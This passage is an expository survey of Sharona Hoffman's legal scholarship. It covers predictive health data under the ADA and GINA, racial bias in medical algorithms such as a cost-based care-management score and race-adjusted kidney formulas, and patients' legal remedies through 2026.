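Hoffman first proposes widening the ADA's protection of people whom an employer regards as impaired to also cover those regarded "as likely to develop a physical or mental impairment in the future". The plaintiff would have to prove only that the employer worried about a condition lasting more than six months, not that it expected a serious disability.

Her second proposal would require employers to tell applicants and workers in writing if they intended to obtain health-related data by any means other than ordinary medical examinations and questions. Hoffman wanted similar rules for the lenders, shops and universities that other parts of the ADA cover. She did not propose banning the use of big data.

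An obvious objection is that the amended law would protect the whole population instead of a vulnerable minority, since everyone is at risk of some illness. Hoffman replied that discrimination law already works this way. Title VII protects men as well as women and white people as well as Black people, and GINA protects everyone. Her reply is convincing and consistent with her 2011 article on immutability, which rejected the idea that these laws exist only for minorities.

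It is harder to decide which predictions an employer may legitimately use. In *The Americans with Disabilities Act and Discrimination Based on Predictive Health Data*, a 2017 blog post, Hoffman imagined a football club that drops a healthy player because its data suggest he will develop a bad back or shoulder. He would have no claim under the current ADA. But a club pays for a player's future fitness, and Hoffman's post does not explain how far into the future its predictions may extend. Rothstein, who considers timing more closely, would let an employer show that a job requires someone to stay well for longer than six months, for example because it involves a year at a remote site.

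Hoffman also suggested possible exceptions for people who choose to take risks, such as by smoking or doing extreme sports, according to BU Law's *Big Data and the Americans with Disabilities Act*, a report on her lecture at Boston University. These exceptions could undo much of the protection, because shopping records and social media readily reveal such behavior.

Rothstein describes another way to amend the ADA, which is to add a fourth definition of disability for people at risk of an impairment that would substantially limit a major life activity. Hoffman's version relies on the "regarded as" definition, and workers covered only by that definition have no right to reasonable accommodation. Under her version, a typist at high risk of carpal tunnel syndrome could sue if her employer fired her because of that risk, but could not demand extra breaks to prevent the condition. Under Rothstein's,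 she could also request the breaks if the predicted condition was serious enough. He cites his own 1997 chapter for this approach, so the idea of extending the ADA to future risk is older than Hoffman's article, though she applied it to a much wider range of data.

### Proof, and the record of GINA

Under Hoffman's amendments, a plaintiff would have to prove that the employer had mined data or bought it from a broker, that it found information predicting her health, and that it rejected her because of what it found. Hoffman concedes that this may be "extremely difficult if not impossible" for many people. Written notice would help mainly in proving the first point. A rejected applicant would still need to learn what her score was and whether it affected the decision. An employer willing to hide its reasons might also fail to send the notice. Hoffman hopes that most employers will obey a clear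 rule voluntarily.

GINA already bans discrimination based on one kind of prediction, so it provides a test of how such a law works. Congress debated versions of it for thirteen years before passing it in 2008, without evidence that genetic discrimination was widespread. In *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* (2019), the law professors Bradley Areheart and Jessica Roberts examined the 184 federal decisions on GINA claims that they found from November 2009 to June 2018. In about 60% of them, the plaintiff had alleged nothing that could support such a claim. Only 48 separate cases involved a plausible GINA claim. Plaintiffs got a favorable result in twelve, and seven of those were procedural victories or left the claim unresolved. No plaintiff in these cases alleged discrimination because of a genetic test result.

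Plaintiffs struggled to prove what the employer knew and why it acted. One woman lost her job the day after a genetic test, before her employer could have known the result. In *Punt v. Kelly Services* (2017), a staffing agency dismissed a temporary worker who had missed work for breast cancer testing. She had told people at work about her family's history of the disease, but the appeals court found that linking this history to her dismissal would require "rank speculation".

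Plaintiffs did much better when they complained that an employer had asked for genetic information. In the best-known case, someone kept defecating in a company's warehouse, and the company made two workers take DNA tests to find the culprit. The tests cleared them both, and in 2015 a jury awarded them $2.2 million. Another court held that an Ohio fire department had requested genetic information by asking about family heart disease on a questionnaire at its annual medical examination. The EEOC also won settlements from employers that had asked about family medical history, even where it did not allege that they had used the answers to discriminate.

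Areheart and Roberts conclude that GINA has mattered more as a privacy law than as a discrimination law. Their count misses private settlements and can't measure how many employers the statute deterred. But it shows a weakness in Hoffman's amendments, because her main proposal would require workers to prove a motive, while a worker who sues over a forbidden question doesn't have to. Areheart and Roberts suggest extending GINA's approach to other sensitive data, such as social media profiles, internet searches and fitness tracking. Hoffman made a similar proposal in 2001, to limit the medical tests an employer could require.

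### What Hoffman took from genetic testing

In *What Genetic Testing Teaches About Long-Term Predictive Health Analytics Regulation* (2019), Hoffman asked why software that predicts illness had caused so much less concern than genetic tests. As genetic testing spread, scholars wrote hundreds of articles about it, a federal working group set up a task force, and professional societies advised doctors on whom to test. Researchers were now building algorithms to predict heart disease, dementia, opioid addiction and suicide, sometimes years in advance, with far less debate.

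Genetic testing had shown that patients easily misunderstand risk. A woman with a BRCA1 mutation has a 55 to 65% chance of developing breast cancer by age 70, so she may never get it. Only 5 to 10% of breast and ovarian cancers are hereditary, so a woman without the mutation still needs mammograms. Clinics usually offer patients counseling before genetic tests. Hoffman wants doctors to offer it too before they disclose a worrying computer prediction, and she wants professional bodies to consider advising against some predictions about children.

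Many predictions will also be wrong. IBM's speech analysis reportedly reached 83% accuracy among patients already at high risk of psychosis. Suppose an employer tested 1,000 applicants, 20 of whom would later develop psychosis, and the test was right for 83% of those who would fall ill and 83% of those who would not. It would flag about 17 of the 20, but also about 167 of the 980 who would stay well. About nine in ten of those flagged would be healthy, and the employer would be unable to tell which.

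To control the trade in predictions, Hoffman renewed her call for wider HIPAA coverage and a right to sue. She now proposed covering almost anyone who collects, analyzes or stores health information, a definition taken from a Texas privacy law. Predictions would count as health information, so a broker could still buy loyalty card records but could not sell a health forecast based on them without the person's consent. The broker would also have to meet HIPAA's security standards and, on request, tell people who had received their information. These changes would make discrimination easier to prove, since a rejected applicant who knew which broker to ask could find out whether it had given her score to the employer.

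She also called for independent experts to check predictive models, including by testing them on real patients in the conditions where doctors would use them. The FDA could not do all of this because its authority over medical devices, even read broadly, covers algorithms for medical care but not those that employers or marketers use for their own purposes.

In September 2019 Hoffman presented these arguments to general readers in *Artificial intelligence in medicine raises legal and ethical concerns*, an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write about their research. She asked readers to imagine learning from an advertisement for memory products that they were at risk of dementia. She also asked whether doctors would end up simply carrying out a computer's instructions, a question that employment law does not address.

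### The law by December 2026

Neither Congress nor the EEOC appears to have adopted Hoffman's rule by December 2026. Elizabeth Brown (2026) warns in *Predictive Health Discrimination* that employers can use AI to identify workers likely to develop disabilities, and that those workers may face discrimination before it is "clearly illegal". In a student note on professional sports, Grant Atwood likewise concludes that a team does not violate the ADA by acting on fears that a healthy athlete will be injured. The EEOC would struggle to protect such workers by itself, because the appeals courts relied on the wording of the statute.

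State disability laws generally follow the federal model, as Rothstein notes, but California's goes further. Even before Hoffman's article, it covered workers whose employer regards them as having a health condition that is not disabling now but may become so. That could help someone whose blood test shows early signs of disease, but it might not help the applicant with the loyalty card, because the employer must still believe that she has some condition today. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 comes closer to Hoffman's second proposal. It requires employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but does not specifically require them to disclose that they have bought data about a worker's health.

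## Discrimination by medical AI, 2020–2026

The predictive software that Hoffman wrote about in 2019 can also harm patients, and some groups more than others. In their 2020 article, Hoffman and Podgurski examined algorithmic discrimination in medicine, which occurs when an algorithm's design, data or use leads to worse results for a protected group. Legal scholars had written much about this problem in hiring, housing and criminal justice, but little about it in health care.

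### How software comes to treat groups differently

Most of the programs Hoffman and Podgurski discuss learn from past cases. Developers supply many examples with the answers attached, such as scans marked cancerous or benign, and the program finds patterns it can apply to new patients. The two scholars describe three main ways this can go wrong.

Measurement error comes from wrong or incomplete records, which they had warned about in 2013. Poor patients' records may have the most gaps, and a program may treat a missing diagnosis as good health.

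Selection bias arises when the patients in a program's training data differ from the patients doctors will use it on. Winterlight Labs, a Toronto company, built a tool to detect Alzheimer's disease from short samples of speech. It worked only for native speakers of a particular Canadian dialect of English, because it counted other people's pauses and mispronunciations as signs of decline.

Feedback loop bias comes from past unequal treatment. One study found that women with heart disease were less likely than men to receive cholesterol-lowering drugs and hospital procedures. The women's records don't show that they should have had more care, so a program trained on those records will probably learn to recommend less for women. Better record-keeping reduces measurement error and a broader sample reduces selection bias, but neither would help here, because the records correctly describe the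 care women received.

Hoffman and Podgurski take their definition of fairness from a 2018 medical article by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues. It has three parts:

- equal outcomes: each group's health benefits equally from the program;
- equal performance: the program is equally accurate for each group;
- equal allocation: the program distributes resources proportionately among groups.

### The care management study

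Their main example is a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for "high-risk care management", a program that gives people with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared them with the patients' later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the program. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who could recommend them for it.

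At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program did not use race as an input. It predicted what each patient would cost the following year, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of medical need. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, even though everyone in the study had insurance. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust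 of doctors and discrimination by them.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new programs on the same data to see how much the choice of target mattered. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the program predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors' judgment did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

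The study used data from one hospital, but the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked. The manufacturer and the researchers then combined predictions of cost and health, which removed more than 80% of the bias by one measure. Hoffman and Podgurski write that flawed algorithms probably reached health systems serving up to 200 million Americans. That claim goes beyond the study, which tested only one program and gives 200 million as an industry estimate for all programs of this type.

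The case also shows that somebody has to decide what a program is for before anyone can test whether it is fair. This program met the standard of equal performance for predicting costs but not for finding the sickest patients.

### Scores that adjust for race

Some medical formulas use race deliberately. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In 2020 a widely used formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same level of kidney function. If a white patient scored 18, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level would score about 20.9. Patients could begin to build up waiting time for a transplant at a score of 20 or below, so only the white patient would qualify.

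Hoffman and Podgurski raise many of the objections Hoffman made in 2005 to race-based prescribing, but they acknowledge that the developers were following patterns in clinical data and trying to improve accuracy. Hoffman was less cautious in a version for general readers, *Biased AI can be bad for your health* (2021), where she wrote that the assumptions behind two other race-adjusted scores, for heart failure and kidney stones, "were wrong". She also noted that these scores are simple formulas and not necessarily part of any AI system.

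Removing race also has drawbacks. Hoffman and Podgurski cite research suggesting that without the kidney adjustment, more Black adults would be diagnosed and gain access to care, but some could no longer donate a kidney and others might have their drug treatment changed. A patient may get a lower dose of a drug, or lose access to it, because her estimated kidney function falls even though her kidneys have not changed.

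Medical bodies have since abandoned several of these adjustments. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organizations recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function without race. The national transplant network barred race-adjusted kidney estimates in 2022, and the next year it began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had disadvantaged. It later removed race from its index of donor kidneys. On average, the new formula still slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients and overestimates it in others. Hospitals had begun dropping the race adjustment before Hoffman and Podgurski published, and the campaign against it came mainly from doctors and medical students.

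### What a patient can do in court

Suppose a hospital's program ranks a Black woman with diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease at the 90th percentile, and a healthier white patient with higher past medical bills at the 98th. Only the white patient gets a place in care management, and the woman later needs emergency treatment that closer attention might have prevented.

A patient who believes a medical AI program discriminated against her might first turn to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Most hospitals are covered because they take Medicare and Medicaid payments. Regulations under Title VI also forbid methods that have a discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact, which would seem to cover the AI program. But in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's English-only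 driving tests, the Supreme Court held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination and that individuals cannot sue to enforce regulations that go further. The patient could still complain to the civil rights office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), but Hoffman and Podgurski found no case in which that office had pursued disparate impact by AI.

Section 1557, the anti-discrimination provision of the Affordable Care Act, covers most health care providers and insurers. It adopts the "enforcement mechanisms" of four older statutes, including Title VI, and courts disagree about what that means. In *Rumble v. Fairview Health Services* (2015), a case brought by a transgender man, a Minnesota federal court held that Congress had created a new claim specific to health care, free of the older statutes' limits. Under that reading, a patient could sue over disparate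 impact. The same year, in a case about the price of Gilead's hepatitis C drugs, a Pennsylvania federal court held instead that Title VI's limits apply to plaintiffs who allege race discrimination under Section 1557. Most later decisions that Hoffman and Podgurski cite follow the Pennsylvania court's approach.

HHS also changed its position, supporting private disparate impact suits in 2016 and withdrawing that support in 2020. Its 2024 rule largely repeated the statute's wording on enforcement, which left the disagreement to the courts.

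The woman's remaining discrimination claim is that the hospital acted intentionally. Some courts accept deliberate indifference as proof of intent, so she need not show hostility to Black patients. She would have to prove that the hospital actually knew about the discrimination, could have corrected it and failed to do so. In *Sunderland v. Bethesda Hospital* (2017), a federal appeals court let a jury consider such a claim against a hospital that kept using a faulty video interpreting system after a deaf patient complained. Hoffman and Podgurski argue that a hospital could be liable in the same way if it learned that its software was keeping minority patients out of care management and did not fix the problem.

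That argument is persuasive when a hospital has audited its scores and ignored the results, but it also gives a cautious hospital a reason not to audit them. Even if the woman won, she might receive little money, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that plaintiffs cannot recover damages for emotional distress under Section 1557.

She might also sue for malpractice, which Hoffman and Podgurski leave aside. A chapter in Solaiman and Cohen's *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024) found no court decision that directly addressed liability for medical AI. Doctors who follow the usual standard of care are generally not liable, whatever the software recommends. The woman's doctor could argue that he treated her diabetes properly and that the nursing team was an addition to the usual care.

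### What the authors borrow from employment law

Hoffman and Podgurski want to give this patient the kind of claim that Willie Griggs had against Duke Power. If she showed that the score disproportionately excluded Black patients, the hospital would have to justify using it. Hoffman and Podgurski point out that plaintiffs have already challenged algorithms in this way in other fields. Hispanic employees sued the Air Force over its promotion system, and Black and Hispanic customers sued Allstate over credit scores that raised their insurance premiums.

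The claim would carry a necessity defense, so a hospital would not be liable if the program helped doctors make sound decisions. In the care management case, the result would depend on the hospital's goal. The patients whom the cost-based program ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, while those chosen by the program that predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1%. A hospital trying to control spending therefore has an argument for the biased version, but that argument is weak if the goal is to treat the sickest patients. Employment law also lets a plaintiff win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose, and the researchers had built one.

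Hoffman and Podgurski would extend the defense to software that leads doctors to treat demographic groups differently, provided it reliably improves care. That is harder to reconcile with employment law. A formula that changes a patient's result because she is Black is not neutral, and in employment law necessity can excuse a neutral rule but not intentional discrimination.

### The right to sue and federal policy

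They mainly propose that Congress add a private right of action for disparate impact to Title VI and the related statutes. Their model is a 2008 bill by Representative John Lewis and Senator Edward Kennedy, which would have let plaintiffs in such cases obtain court orders and legal fees but not damages. They concede that amending Title VI would affect every federally funded program, including schools and transport, so they suggest amending only Section 1557 as a narrower alternative. In 2023 they again urged Congress to let patients sue, this time naming manufacturers as well as providers as potential defendants, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Sharona Hoffman and Data Sciences' Andy Podgurski discuss potential of unintentional discrimination* (2023).

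The necessity defense and the lack of damages address much of the concern that hospitals might drop useful software to avoid lawsuits. A more serious problem is that few patients would know they had a claim. The woman in the example may never learn that she had a score, let alone how other patients scored. Hoffman and Podgurski encourage doctors to discuss their use of AI with patients but do not propose requiring it.

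Congress does not appear to have passed either amendment by December 2026. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority, and that December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact regulations under Title VI. Hoffman and Podgurski's best argument for private suits was their 2020 warning that government enforcement depends on political priorities.

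### Oversight, testing and monitoring

Hoffman and Podgurski also supported the idea behind the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that would have required large companies to check their automated systems for bias and fix what they found. Some critics objected to the bill's vague definitions and regulatory burden, and others thought the Federal Trade Commission was too weak to enforce it. Hoffman and Podgurski objected that it would miss many health care providers, since it mainly covered companies with over $50 million in annual revenue or data on a million people. They wanted HHS to regulate all providers' algorithms and were open to letting injured patients sue. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but it does not appear to have become law.

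State laws differ. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, covering unintended effects and health care decisions, but postponed it the next year. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI in a discriminatory way when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, which would help with the problem of hidden scores. But the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, which disparate impact alone is not enough to prove. Hoffman and Podgurski preferred a national standard because vendors and hospital chains work across state lines. In December 2025, Trump also called for a national standard, but a light one, and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

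They ask only that the FDA consider fairness whenever it reviews medical AI. The agency moved toward this in January 2025 with draft guidance that advised makers of AI devices to report how well their devices work for different demographic groups. But a year later it relaxed its policy on software that advises doctors, leaving more of that software unreviewed. A program that assigns nurses to patients may not count as a medical device, so FDA review might never have caught the care management bias.

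Their technical advice is more detailed. Developers should consult patients and discrimination experts before writing the software, and make sure the training data adequately represents small groups. Before release, they should test the program on new patients and report its accuracy separately for each group. Hospitals should keep checking afterward, because their patients may change, and should stop using a program they cannot fix.

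A program's effect also depends on how a clinic uses it. Epic, a large vendor of health records software, released a tool that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. The tool flagged many poor patients, who often have trouble with transport or childcare. When they did arrive, their visits were rushed. Some users decided instead to use the same predictions to send these patients reminders and offer them help.

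Testing cannot settle which kind of fairness to aim for. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 in A and 200 in B are seriously ill, and the hospital has 150 places in care management. If it gives each group 75 places, it helps 75% of the seriously ill people in group A but only 37.5% in group B. If it gives every seriously ill person the same chance, group A gets 50 places and group B gets 100. Both splits could be called proportionate, the first to group size and the second to the number of seriously ill patients. Hoffman and Podgurski accept that no program can satisfy every definition of fairness and that developers will have to set priorities. Their position is realistic, but it gives a hospital little guidance on which priority the law would accept.

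The federal provision closest to their advice is the part of the 2024 Section 1557 rule on "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. This weakens providers' incentive to avoid examining their tools. But the duty applies only to tools that use such traits as inputs. The care management program did not use race, so a hospital would have to examine it only because it used age and sex.

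The provision appears to remain in force, but HHS is unlikely to enforce it vigorously because of the order against disparate impact enforcement. There is no good evidence that Hoffman and Podgurski influenced the provision. Hoffman's curriculum vitae, published by Case Western Reserve University, lists citations of her articles in rules and court decisions, but none for this article.

### Health data and government information, 2025–2026

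Hoffman returned to privacy with "Medical Data Privacy and Security in the AI Age", a chapter in Altman and Schwan's *Ethics and Medical Technology* (2025). In her next major article, *Health Information Purges, Suppression, and Distortion* (2026), she accuses the second Trump administration of removing thousands of health webpages, censoring scientific publications and spreading falsehoods about vaccines and fluoride. She had previously attributed bad data mostly to careless record-keeping or poor research methods, but here she blames deliberate government decisions.

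She argues that these practices may violate the First Amendment, the right to due process and several statutes, including the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency action. She expects plaintiffs who seek damages to fail because the government is immune from most suits, and she considers court orders more realistic. In *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, physicians said that the loss of federal webpages made it harder to treat low-income patients. They won a temporary order in February 2025 and later a permanent injunction.

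Hoffman's evidence of harm is uneven. Some Texas children needed treatment for vitamin A poisoning after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promoted the vitamin for measles, a fairly direct connection. She also cites the 2,255 measles cases confirmed in the United States in 2025, but it is much harder to say how many resulted from federal statements. Her case for going to court is stronger, since judges have already made agencies restore deleted pages. She concedes that judges have few ways to make an agency comply if it refuses, because appeals courts generally block penalties against officials held in contempt.
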